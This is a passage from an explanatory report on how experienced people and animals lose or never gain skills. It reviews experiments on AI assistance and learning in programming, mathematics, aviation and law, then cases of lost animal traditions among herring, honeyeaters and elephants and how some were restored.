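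The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records while dealing with any that were missing. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had to find bugs, say what code did and answer questions about the library's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

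On average, the group with AI scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin equate to two grades. The group wasn't reliably faster either, since some members spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The difference in scores was largest on the debugging questions. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI did better at debugging because they had to fix more of their own mistakes. This explanation fits Bainbridge's view of how plant operators learn.

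Programmers in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted them into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
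| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people with the best scores had the assistant write their code, as some low scorers did, but then questioned it until they understood the result. Typing the code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference. These results are only weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning, because the programmers chose their own approach and the groups are tiny. The high scorers may have asked better questions because they were already more curious or more able.

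The programmers' own reports match the quiz results. Those with AI rated their learning lower, and some wrote that they had felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. This evidence is self-reported, as are the complaints Newman and colleagues collected from developers who felt that code review was teaching them less.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, and nobody's job depended on learning the library. Shen and Tamkin expect today's coding agents to do more damage than a chat assistant because they leave people with even less to do. That is a reasonable guess, but this experiment did not test it. In their first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. Employers who ask staff to practise without AI may also find this hard to enforce.

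### School mathematics, fractions and puzzles

Other experiments have produced similar results in other subjects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes one by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but then 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. Some students used a version that guided them towards the answer, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that this largely removed the harm.

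After using AI, adults can also do worse at things they learned long ago. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had it. The gap was much larger in the first experiment, 57 against 74 percent, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated it.

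Most of the harm was among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped more than the comparison group, which had no AI and solved 77 percent. People who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group. Here too, people chose how to use the assistant, and their choices seem to reflect existing differences between them, since those who had the AI but ignored it solved 89 percent.

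The people without AI probably did better because they had just had 11 rounds of practice that the AI users had mostly missed, and because the AI users no longer felt like making the effort. A quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. Pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so participants lost no money by giving up. A reviewer whose name is on a safety-critical change has more reason to persist. The result still matters for oversight, because an organisation that loses its AI tools will ask people to do slow, tedious work shortly after they have got used to instant answers.

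*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, which may be partly because people who needed help were more likely to ask for it.

Better design can limit the damage. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some learners received feedback meant to make them think about how they were using the AI. On a later unaided test, they did about as well as learners who had never used the AI, but no better. Earlier attempts to restrict the answers an AI gives also failed to make learners do better than those without AI. AI seems to help most when it leaves the task to the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed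 and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures, which is a very large gain.

Most of these experiments test whether people can do a task, not whether they can check one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises an exception, a study by Rani and colleagues (2026). Participants judged whether claims were true, with AI help, in sessions over several weeks. The AI improved their judgments while they had it. Their accuracy before each session's help did not improve, and their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI declined over the weeks. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so boredom or harder claims could also explain the decline.

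### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than programmers have worked with AI. Gan and Gan summarise two studies of how well pilots can still fly without it. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that those who relied on cockpit automation had kept their hand control better than the thinking that manual flight requires, such as knowing where the aircraft is, working out what to do next and noticing when an instrument is wrong.

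The pilots' results matter for code reviewers, whose work is almost entirely mental. The results agree with a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills decay faster when the task is mental than when it is physical. Pilots who can still handle the controls well may also overestimate their overall competence. People often discover what they have forgotten only when they can no longer use the automation, as the staff of an accounting firm did when they lost their software.

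In the other study, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach to a runway by hand. Recent flying predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked manual skill to recent flying. A long career thus seems to offer only limited protection against losing manual skill, which may be why aviation regulators require recent practice.

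The same result also suggests that a rusty pilot might recover by flying more, if recent practice matters more than years since training. But Haslbeck and Hoermann compared different pilots and did not test the same pilots before and after extra practice. Pilots who often fly by hand may do so because they are good at it.

It is also hard to know how much practice pilots get at flying by hand. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

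### People who got better

Working with AI can also improve what people do without it. Autor and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patent lawyers at 11 American firms to work with or without an AI drafting tool for three months. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers took part and that, at the end, those who had used AI still outperformed the others by about a third of a standard deviation when working without it. According to the registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, graders did not know who had used AI. The lawyers had to critique existing drafts as well as write new ones, which is closer to oversight than what most of the other experiments tested.

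However, only the senior lawyers clearly gained. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Yao reports the trial's interpretation that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Senior lawyers already know what a good patent application looks like, so they can learn from an AI draft by critiquing it. A junior who can't tell a good draft from a bad one can't learn this way.

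Experienced lawyers improved while experienced Polish doctors got worse. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that lawyers using a drafting tool still have to decide whether each sentence is right, whereas a system that marks growths does the searching for doctors. The senior lawyers would then have kept practising the skill that the researchers measured, while the doctors practised it less.

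Call-centre workers seem to have learned from AI too. When their AI assistant broke down, they still handled chats faster than before they started using it, according to a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) that Yao cites. They may have picked up good replies from its suggestions.

Chess has a longer record of people learning from machines that play better than they do. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The gains went mostly to weaker players, and ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. Yao points out that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves. Tournaments also ban computers, so players regularly find out how well they play without one. Few programmers get this practice or this test when one agent writes the code and another reviews it.

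Yao's own study looks for the same difference among 10,419 competitive programmers on Codeforces, a website where people can use AI freely in practice. Yao could not see who was using AI, so the study looks for likely traces of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick rounds of debugging. Ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly improved slightly more slowly, about 6 percent less than average. Among recent entrants who had qualified for an elite contest that bans AI, those whose practice shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that did somewhat better. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who had used AI to do more practice and kept out those who had used it to do less. But the traces are ambiguous, because people who are simply getting better also solve more problems at the first attempt.

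### What kind of loss each study found

The evidence for never-skilling, where people fail to learn a skill in the first place, is stronger than the evidence for deskilling, where experienced people lose a skill they had. Several randomised experiments have found that learners who let AI do the work learn less, although most of these experiments lasted less than a day. The evidence for deskilling comes mainly from pilots and the Polish doctors, and researchers did not randomly assign people to work with automation in either case.

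Hardly anyone has tested whether people can regain skills lost through working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues came closest by observing doctors who returned to working without AI, but they had not established that the doctors had lost any skill. Gan and Gan note that the medical and aviation studies do not show how long it takes to restore a skill through training.

| Study | What it found | Did it test recovery? |
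|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Polish doctors | Possibly lost skill, though changed habits or different patients could explain it | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norwegian doctors | No clear loss after AI was gone | Partly, but with no measured loss to recover from |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japanese doctors | No loss of skill over three years | No |
| Casner and colleagues, pilots | Lost skill, more in thinking than in hand control | No |
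| Haslbeck and Hoermann, pilots | Weaker skill in pilots with less recent practice | No |
| Shen and Tamkin, programmers | Skill never formed | No |
| Bastani and colleagues, school students | Skill never formed | No |
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, logic puzzles | Probably skill never formed | No |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Missed practice and less effort within one session | No |
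| Rani and colleagues, checking claims | Falling accuracy, cause unclear | No |
| Jussupow and colleagues, diagnosis | Over-reliance in the moment | No |
| Autor and colleagues, patent lawyers | Skill gained by seniors, mixed results for juniors | No |
| Yao, competitive programmers | Skill possibly slower to form in some, with no sign of this in the elite group | No |
| Gaessler and Piezunka, chess players | Skill gained, mostly by weaker players | No |

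## What is lost when experienced animals disappear?

Some species learn essential behaviour from their elders, and biologists have followed several populations in which the elders died or became too scarce to learn from. In the best-documented cases, the population survived but the behaviour changed or disappeared.

In many species, birdsong and migration routes are part of animal culture. Young animals acquire them through social learning, which means they learn from what others do and not only by trial and error.

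### How researchers tell culture from instinct

Animals in a group may behave alike because they inherited the behaviour or because each solved the same problem in the same way. To show that they learned it from one another, researchers look for differences between groups that neither genes nor surroundings can explain.

Regent honeyeaters, songbirds from south-eastern Australia, provide unusually clear evidence. *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird* (Crates, Langmore and colleagues, 2021) found that males in two breeding areas sang distinct songs, although the species is a single genetic population. Males bred in captivity, which had usually grown up apart from adults, sang a shorter and simpler song than wild birds. A few wild males sang the songs of other species, which they are very unlikely to have inherited.

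Researchers can rarely make such clean comparisons with migrating fish. They have to tag the fish, track where they go, and check whether their routes change after the makeup of their groups changes.

### The herring that stopped swimming south

Norwegian spring-spawning herring, the world's largest herring population, winter off northern Norway. For about a century, many swam as far as 1,300 km south to spawn off Møre, on the west coast. The journey takes a lot of energy, but the larvae probably survive better there. In 2021 the main spawning area moved abruptly, about 800 km north to waters off the Lofoten islands. Slotte, Salthaug and colleagues (2025), in *Herring spawned poleward following fishery-induced collective memory loss*, argue that the population had lost its memory of the old route.

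Herring normally learn a route by following other herring. Hakai Magazine's *How Do Herring Learn to Migrate?* describes how a young Pacific herring joins a school, follows it to the bay where the school breeds and memorises the way. The next spring it makes the trip again, and a new batch of young fish follows.

Slotte and his colleagues think two events together broke this process in Norway. Between 2017 and 2022, boats overfished the stock and targeted older herring, which are larger and sell for more. Meanwhile, a very large cohort hatched in 2016 was maturing, so many newcomers had few experienced fish to follow. "The new generation had to improvise," Slotte says in the Institute of Marine Research's *Herring suffered collective memory loss and forgot about their spawning ground*.

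Slotte and colleagues describe this as a failure to reach a threshold of memory, the minimum presence of experienced fish that newcomers need to pick up a route. A threshold makes sense because a school travels together. If one fish in ten knows the way to Møre, either those fish lead the rest there or the whole school ends up somewhere else. According to Nautilus' *How these fish lost their memory*, computer models had already suggested that removing enough older fish can disrupt a migration. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for herring, but few old fish were left when the route changed, so Slotte and colleagues infer that the population had probably fallen below it.

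Between 2016 and 2023, researchers tagged 200,000 herring in their wintering area and recorded the tagged fish that boats later landed in Norway and Iceland. The surviving old herring kept spawning at Møre until the 2016 cohort became the majority of the spawning population, after 2020. Then they followed the young fish to Lofoten, so the population abandoned the route to Møre while it still included fish that had swum it. Slotte's explanation is that herring will not leave their school, even when it heads somewhere unfamiliar.

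### Did a warmer sea drive them north?

Slotte's team at first suspected that climate change had made the southern waters too warm for young herring, Nautilus reports. The published paper concludes that climate change was a contributing factor which, along with constraints on migration, reduced the overlap between old fish and newcomers in place and time, so the young had even less chance to learn.

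Some evidence counts against climate as the main cause. Simulations of the energy needed for the journey showed that the herring had ample reserves to reach Møre. The old fish also kept going there until the young ones outnumbered them, which would be odd if the water had become intolerable. However, this was one shift in one population, and there was no similar stock with its old fish spared by fishing for comparison, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

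Herring may also find their spawning grounds without help from elders. The Thünen Institute's *First evidence herring return to their birthplace to spawn* (2025) describes a study in which most herring in the western Baltic went back to where they had hatched. If Norwegian herring relied on the same ability, many of the 2016 cohort should have gone to Møre, since the population was still spawning there when they hatched. They went to Lofoten instead, so a homing instinct alone can't explain where this population spawns.

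### Has the 2022 cohort gone back?

Slotte has not ruled out a return. Herring spawn over a wider area when there are more of them, so another very large cohort might reach Møre again. He had hopes for the herring that hatched in 2022, which he expected to mature in 2026 and 2027.

The herring had not returned by early 2026. The Institute of Marine Research's 2025 spawning survey, *Fordeling og mengde av norsk vårgytende sild under gytesesongen i 2025* (2025), found most of the fish off Lofoten and very few on the traditional grounds. Salthaug and Stenevik (2026), in *Distribution and abundance of Norwegian spring-spawning herring during the spawning season*, report much the same for February 2026. Their two ships covered the coast from Møre to the far north and met no significant schools until close to the southern end of Lofoten. Spawning was later than usual, so some fish may have moved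 on after the ships left. But Korsøen (2026), in *The course of the fisheries per week 12*, notes that the winter fleet made its last catch on 7 March west of Helgeland, south of Lofoten but still well north of Møre.

The 2022 cohort has barely had a chance to choose, though. It made up only 13 percent of the herring in the February survey. In May, it was the most numerous cohort in an international survey of the Norwegian Sea, at 33 percent, according to the *IESNS survey report 2026* (2026). Many of its members were probably still too young in February to be on the spawning grounds, so the 2027 season will be a better test.

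The 2022 herring will have few older fish to guide them to Møre. Only about 5 percent of the fish that Salthaug and Stenevik counted had hatched before 2016, and the 2016 cohort now leads the way to Lofoten instead. If the 2022 herring do reach Møre, they will probably have found it on their own.

It is not clear that the move has harmed the herring. The Institute of Marine Research considers Møre the better spawning ground and warns that the population may suffer in the long run. It also expects trouble for seabirds, because larvae from the new grounds do not drift past the big colonies at Røst. But the 2021 and 2022 cohorts, which hatched after the move, were 19 and 65 percent more abundant in the May survey than the average for fish of their age since 1996. Stenevik cautions in the institute's *Går ut med foreløpige resultater fra maitoktet i Norskehavet* that it is too early to tell how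 strong either cohort is.

Slotte wants advice on fishing quotas to account for the ages of the fish. Quotas currently limit only the total weight of the catch, which gives boats no reason to spare the older, more valuable herring. *Fishy culture in a changing world*, a review of social learning in fish, warns that fisheries elsewhere may be removing knowledge in the same way.

### Honeyeaters with nobody to learn from

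Until the mid-twentieth century, regent honeyeaters roamed in flocks of hundreds. Habitat destruction has left an estimated 200 to 400 birds, scattered over a range about the size of Italy.

A young male cannot learn his song from his father, who stops singing while there are young to raise and chases them away before he starts again. The young bird has to find other adult males to learn from, and songbirds' songs usually become fixed after the first year of life. Crates and colleagues think many young males now fail to find a tutor in time and copy whatever other birds are nearby.

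The researchers classified the songs of 146 wild males seen between 2015 and 2019. Eighteen of them (12 percent) sang no regent honeyeater song and instead sang like little wattlebirds, noisy friarbirds or one of several other species. In total, 27 percent of males differed from the local norm, including those that sang a shortened song or one from another region. To check these classifications, the researchers played a sample of recordings to seven professional ornithologists, who chose the same song type 89 percent of the time.

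Males that sang other species' songs had fewer males of their own species within both 1 km and 50 km. At least four were more than 100 km from the nearest known male. This fits the idea that they grew up without tutors. However, the researchers recorded where these birds lived as adults and could not observe which birds they had heard when young. *Animal culture*, an overview of its importance for conservation, mentions a similar case in Albert's lyrebirds, whose songs have become simpler where broken-up habitat has left fewer tutors.

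In Crates and colleagues' statistical model, males with an atypical song had about a tenth of the odds of having a mate that males with the local song had. Males with atypical songs that did find a mate were also less likely to reach the egg stage, mainly because those with the shortened song seldom did. Among birds that nested, song made no difference to whether they raised young.

These figures don't prove that atypical songs deter females. *Conserving avian vocal culture* points out that males with atypical songs tend to live where the birds are sparsest and females are hardest to find. A male with a typical song might also have failed to find a mate there.

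Song itself may affect whether a male finds a mate. Six males in the Blue Mountains, the species' main breeding area, sang the full song of the Northern Tablelands, the other breeding area, and they too were much less likely to have mates. Yet recordings from 1986 to 2011 show that Blue Mountains males used to sing something close to that song. If females now prefer whatever song is common locally, a male that recovered the old one could be at a disadvantage. Six birds are too few to be confident of this, but later events also suggest it.

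From 2015 to 2019, between 5 and 10 percent of Blue Mountains males sang the shortened song, with half as many syllables as the typical one. Since 2020, 50 to 75 percent have sung it each year, according to Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity*. As the short song spread, the males that sang it became significantly more likely to find mates. Appleby and colleagues suggest that a simpler song is less of a disadvantage as it becomes the normal one.

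That is good for those males, but it also makes the loss harder to detect. Comparing males can only show whether some do worse than their neighbours. If every male sang the short song, the comparison would show no disadvantage, even if the species had become worse at attracting mates over long distances. Crates and colleagues leave open whether the loss of song is contributing to the honeyeaters' decline.

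### Elephants and the drought of 1993

A honeyeater needs his song every breeding season. Elephants may need to know the way to distant water only once in several decades.

In 1993, Tarangire National Park in Tanzania had its worst drought in 35 years. Pettorelli, Foley and Foley studied which elephant calves survived it in *Severe drought and calf survival in elephants*. Over nine months, 16 of the 81 calves in three groups died, according to Live Science's *Elephants' Legendary Memories Help Herds Survive*. Two of the groups left the park, presumably to look for food and water, and lost five of their 54 calves (9 percent). The group that stayed lost 11 of its 27 (41 percent), according to *Can memory save elephants from climate change disruption?* (2008).

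The proposed explanation is that older females remembered where their families had gone in an earlier drought. There had been no drought as bad for 35 years, so a female would have had to be around 40 to remember one. Poachers had killed most of the park's females over 40. Charles Foley, who led the study, says in the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Recent study suggests experience of old matriarchs may help herds survive* that the results "seem to support the hypothesis" that such females become crucial in extreme conditions.

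Foley's caution is justified. There were only three groups, and the one that stayed might have done so for some other reason, such as a different usual range. Calves of young mothers were more likely to die than those of experienced mothers, but experienced mothers may be better at keeping calves alive for many reasons unrelated to remembering water. The study also didn't show that elephants pass this knowledge on. An old female's memory of a water hole becomes culture only if younger elephants follow her there and can later find the way without her.

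Even so, the case illustrates how knowledge that is rarely used could disappear unnoticed. In ordinary years, a group that no longer knows the way to distant water can feed, breed and grow just as well as one that does. Someone counting Tarangire's elephants in 1992 would have had no reason to worry about one group more than the others. A drought exposes the gap, but it is also a very bad time to start searching for water.

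### How a population can outlive what it knew

In each case, knowledge probably stopped passing from old to young, which a count of survivors can easily miss. To learn, a young animal has to be in the same place as an experienced one at the right time, and follow its lead. Herring schools still had old fish, but too few to set the direction. Some honeyeaters still sing the full song, but a young male 100 km away can't learn it from them. If the explanation for Tarangire is right, one group of elephants had plenty of mothers, but none old enough to have lived through such a drought.

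More births don't repair this kind of break and may make it worse. The herring that improvised in 2021 have since become the elders that newcomers follow, and a honeyeater that learned the short song can teach it to the next young male. A generation that has learned something different passes it on, and the larger that generation is, the fewer of its successors will meet anyone who knew the old way.

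How soon the harm appears depends largely on how often the animals need the knowledge they have lost. A male honeyeater with the wrong song may suffer for it in his first breeding season. If Lofoten is a poor place to spawn, the damage will show only after several cohorts have hatched there and grown up, and good or bad years at sea could hide it for longer. For an elephant group, the delay could be 35 years or more. By then, most of the females that remembered the last great drought would have died of old age, even without poaching.

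## What has brought lost animal traditions back?

Conservationists sometimes try to revive a lost or fading socially learned behaviour in a population. Aplin, Crates and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning and culture in birds*, call this cultural rescue, by analogy with genetic rescue, in which people move animals into a small population to restore its genetic variety. The outcome has depended heavily on how much of the old behaviour was left, and the same may be true of human skills.

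### Bighorn sheep on empty ranges

Many bighorn sheep in western North America migrate between seasonal ranges, eating young plants as they come up in one place after another. In the late 1800s, hunting and diseases caught from domestic sheep wiped out many herds. Wildlife managers have been restocking the empty ranges since 1922. By 2015 they had moved at least 21,500 sheep in more than 1,460 projects, according to *Restoration of bighorn sheep*, at a cost of millions of dollars and with mixed success.

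Some of the released sheep came from migratory herds but had never seen their new surroundings. If migration were mainly instinctive, they should have migrated anyway. To test this in *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?*, Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues (2018) put GPS collars on 80 sheep when managers released them, and on 129 sheep from four herds that had existed for more than 200 years. They counted a sheep as migratory if its track showed it moving between distinct seasonal ranges. In the old herds, 65 to 100 percent of the sheep migrated, compared with only seven of the 80 released sheep.

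All seven had joined herds that managers had established about 30 years earlier, so no sheep released on an empty range migrated. Jesmer and colleagues infer that the seven learned from the residents, though nobody observed the learning directly. The researchers found no sign that the new ranges offered less reason to migrate. They used satellite images to map how spring growth spread across each landscape, and neither the distance it travelled nor the difference in timing from place to place predicted how many sheep migrated.

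They also measured how well each animal kept up with the new growth. The satellite images gave the date when the plants in each patch of land were at their best, and the GPS track gave the date when the animal was there. The fewer days between the two, the better its timing. Good timing is easier in some landscapes than in others, so the researchers compared each animal with two simulated ones on the same land, one that moved at random and one that always knew where the best food was. On this scale, sheep in the old herds knew about twice as much as newly released sheep.

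To find out how long animals take to learn a landscape, Jesmer and colleagues added four more bighorn herds and five moose populations, which had been in place for about 10 to 110 years. The longer a population had been there, the better its animals timed their movements and the more of them migrated. Migration took decades to become common, which is several generations, since a generation of sheep or moose lasts about seven years. The researchers think each generation learned what the last one knew and added something from its own experience.

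This evidence comes largely from comparing populations of different ages, so other differences between them could explain some of the pattern. Crowding probably does not, since sheep and moose migrated just as much after disease, predators or habitat loss had reduced their numbers. The study shows that the habit of migrating came back, but it did not test whether the new herds use the same routes as the herds that died out. The new herds could have learned those routes only by finding them again. Jesmer and colleagues expect a herd to feed less efficiently and grow more slowly while it is still learning.

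### Two honeyeaters that still knew the song

Regent honeyeaters had slightly more to start from. Zoos breed these birds to release into the wild. The zoo population began with nestlings collected in 1995 and raised by hand. Keepers then housed each year's young males together, so the birds seem to have learned to sing mainly from one another. As adults they still sounded like warbling juveniles. Most of the released birds failed to establish a breeding territory or pair with a wild mate, and their odd song may be one reason.

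In 2019 Taronga Zoo in Sydney took in two wild males that sang the full Blue Mountains song. No other bird in the zoo population sang it. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, describe how they used the pair as live tutors, meaning experienced birds that share an aviary with learners and interact with them. The work ran for three breeding seasons from 2020, at the Sydney zoo and its sister zoo in Dubbo. The researchers changed their methods each year in the light of the last year's results, and ended up with six treatments:

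| What the young males had | Young males per group | Did they learn the wild song? |
|---|---|---|
| No tutoring | 9 | No |
| Recordings only | 9 | No |
| One live tutor | 13 | No |
| Recordings only, in small groups | 4 or 5 | No |
| One live tutor and recordings, in small groups | 4 or 5 | Yes |
| Two live tutors, in small groups | 4 or 5 | Yes |

At the end of the season, the researchers recorded each young male, measured nine features of his song and calculated how far it was from the average wild song. In the two successful treatments, they could not statistically distinguish the young males' songs from wild ones. These males were at most seven months old when recorded, and a honeyeater's song may not settle until he is about a year old. But four of them taught the song to other birds a year later, so it evidently lasted.

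None of the birds learned the song from recordings alone, even though loudspeakers in the aviaries played the songs of 25 wild males from sunrise to sunset. They played about one song every 25 seconds at the busiest times of day, and the researchers doubled the rate in the second season. A year before these results appeared, *Strategies for integrating animal social learning and culture into conservation translocation practice* (Greggor, de Silva and colleagues, 2025) had named regent honeyeaters as a species whose song zoos could maintain with recordings. A live tutor can have a strong effect on a young songbird. Aplin and colleagues mention laboratory experiments in which North American sparrows with live tutors learned the song of an African finch.

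A live tutor was not enough either when he had 13 pupils. The young males crowded around him and practised on each other. In small groups, the adult could more easily control the best spots, such as the feeders. When young birds met him there, the researchers saw the head-bobbing and bill-snapping that accompany the climax of the song. These observations were casual, but they suggest that pupils need a lot of the tutor's attention.

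However, the tutor of the large group also arrived late. By then his oldest pupils had gone two and a half months without an adult to copy, and they may have passed their own faulty songs to the younger ones. The large group might have done better if he had been there from the start, so the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of the delay.

The researchers also had to use whatever aviaries were free, and their statistical model could not account for differences between sites or aviary types. All the groups that had only recordings were in Dubbo, whereas most of the successful groups were in Sydney. Site probably doesn't explain all of the results, because the large group failed in Sydney and one of the small groups with two live tutors was in Dubbo. Aviary type can't easily explain them either, since the large group failed in the same type of aviary where small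 groups with two tutors later succeeded. The evidence that live tutors work better than recordings is therefore fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence for small groups.

Once a few young males had learned the song, the number of possible teachers grew quickly. Eight males learned it in the second season, and four of them tutored others in the third alongside the two wild birds. By the end, 32 males sang it, or 42 percent of the males in the zoo population. Appleby and colleagues say the method costs little and needs only simple changes to how keepers house the birds.

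Meanwhile the full song had effectively disappeared from the wild, where most males now sing the shortened version. Only the zoo birds can still pass it on, and if the zoo had started looking for tutors a few years later, it might not have found any.

The old song may not help the birds after release, because wild females may now prefer the short one. In an earlier study, zoo-bred females preferred the zoo males' song to the wild one. The females in the experiment grew up hearing the same tutors as the males, which might change their preference, but nobody has tested this. Appleby and colleagues want to keep teaching the full song anyway. They doubt that a breeding programme could keep up with a wild song that is changing so fast, and they note that zoo-bred birds make up a growing share of the wild population, so the full song could become normal again.

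### Aircraft in place of parents

Whooping cranes had stopped migrating through eastern North America more than a century before conservationists tried to bring them back, so no bird was left to show the way. From 2001, people in crane costumes raised captive-bred chicks and trained them to follow an ultralight aircraft. In the autumn, pilots led the young cranes from Wisconsin to Florida. As Teitelbaum, Converse and colleagues (2016) explain in *Experience drives innovation of new migration patterns of whooping cranes*, each bird made this journey behind an aircraft only once. It flew back in the spring and made all its later migrations without human help.

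One trip guided by an aircraft was enough to start a migration tradition that the cranes then improved. *Social learning of migratory performance* (Mueller, O'Hara and colleagues, 2013) analysed eight years of the cranes' later flights. Cranes strayed less from a straight line when they flew with older birds, and seven years of experience made a flight 38 percent more accurate. It made no difference whether the birds were related. In later years, some young cranes followed other cranes instead of an aircraft even on their first migration.

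The cranes also changed what the pilots had taught them. The original trip was almost 1,800 km long, but by 2015 the average migration was less than 900 km. The cranes had found 65 of the population's 68 wintering sites without an aircraft. Groups with older birds were the first to stop further north, where winters had warmed and grain was plentiful. A group's new wintering site was about 40 km closer to Wisconsin for each extra year of its oldest bird's age. Younger birds then took up the habit. None of the one-year-olds made the shorter journey in 2006, but three-quarters did in 2015.

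A few experienced animals can have this much influence because a group travels together. *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture* (Berdahl, Kao and colleagues, 2018) reviews computer models in which a small number of informed animals can guide a whole group, even if the others can't tell which ones are informed. Their influence drops sharply if there are fewer than a certain number of them. That fits the Norwegian herring, which gave up their old route while some fish that knew it were still alive. Song seems to be different, because honeyeaters can't learn it just by going along with the group.

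The reintroduced cranes have been much less successful at raising chicks than at migrating. In 2016 the partnership that runs the crane project ended the aircraft flights. Seventy chicks had hatched in the wild since 2005, but only ten had survived long enough to fly, according to WPR's *Whooping Crane Conservationists Consider New Plans After Ending Aircraft-Assisted Migrations*. Pete Fasbender of the US Fish and Wildlife Service said the cranes were poor at incubating eggs and even worse as parents. He thought the costumed people who raised them as chicks had failed to give them many of the cues adult cranes would, partly because nobody knew what those cues were. The partnership planned to have adult cranes raise more of the chicks.

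In University of Maryland's *Whooping cranes stay the course when they follow a wise old bird*, Sarah Converse, who worked on both migration studies, described the managers as "trying to restore a culture" and said the birds needed time to get breeding right. A decade later, Thompson, Caven and colleagues (2025) report in *Whooping Crane Chick Survival in the Reintroduced Eastern Migratory Population* that the cranes form pairs, defend territories, build nests and lay fertile eggs, but still don't raise enough young to sustain the population. The partnership had aimed for a self-sustaining flock of 125. In July 2026 the population was 64 birds, 15 of them hatched in the wild, according to the International Crane Foundation's *Whooping Crane Eastern Population Update* (2026).

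A lack of crane parents may not be the main reason the cranes have trouble raising chicks. In Wisconsin, biting black flies bother them on their nests. *EMP field team annual report 2025* (Thompson, 2026) describes how staff took the eggs from eight early nests so that the pairs would nest again after the flies had gone. If the flies are the main problem, the cranes may know how to raise chicks. But Fasbender's concern applies to any substitute teacher. The pilots could teach the route because they knew that young cranes needed to learn it, but they could not teach something they didn't know about.

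People have also led northern bald ibis, another migratory bird, along a route. Aplin and colleagues report that the trainers established an entirely new route rather than recovering an old tradition. The new route should suit the birds better as the climate changes.

Some species will not accept a substitute for their own family. *Family life is critical for migration and survival* describes young swans that were separated from their families. Only one formed a close bond with another swan, although there were plenty around. The separated swans were also much more likely to die within a year, whereas an earlier study of sandhill cranes found that how long families stayed together made no difference to survival. The stress of losing their families could have contributed to the swans' deaths. Still, the contrast with whooping cranes, which learn from unrelated birds, suggests that having experienced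 animals nearby is not always enough.

### Older bulls for young elephants

When a place has lost its experienced animals, people can sometimes bring in others from elsewhere. In the 1990s, young male elephants in Pilanesberg National Park in South Africa began killing white rhinos. Slotow and van Dyk estimate that the elephants killed up to 49. The elephants were orphans from Kruger National Park, where staff had killed their families to control elephant numbers, and they had grown up without older males. They came into musth, a state of high hormone levels and aggression, at about 18 instead of the usual 28.

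In early 1998 the park brought in six older bulls from Kruger. The young males' musth subsided, and by late 2001 elephants had killed no more rhinos there, according to *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park* (Slotow, Balfour and Howison, 2001). The paper is mainly about Hluhluwe-Umfolozi, a second South African park whose elephants also descended from young orphans. Elephants killed 63 rhinos there between 1991 and 2001, 21 of them in the second half of 1999. The park introduced ten older bulls in May 2000. The killings became less frequent that year, and from September 2000 to October 2001 there were only two.

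Neither park left a comparable group of young males without older bulls, so other causes are possible. Staff at Pilanesberg had also been shooting the males they found closest to dead rhinos. Shooting had stopped the killings before, but only until the next young male matured, whereas the calm after the bulls arrived lasted more than three years. Slotow and colleagues had little more than a year of results from the second park, where the killings had once stopped for three and a half years without older bulls. Together, though, the results from the two parks are good evidence that the bulls helped.

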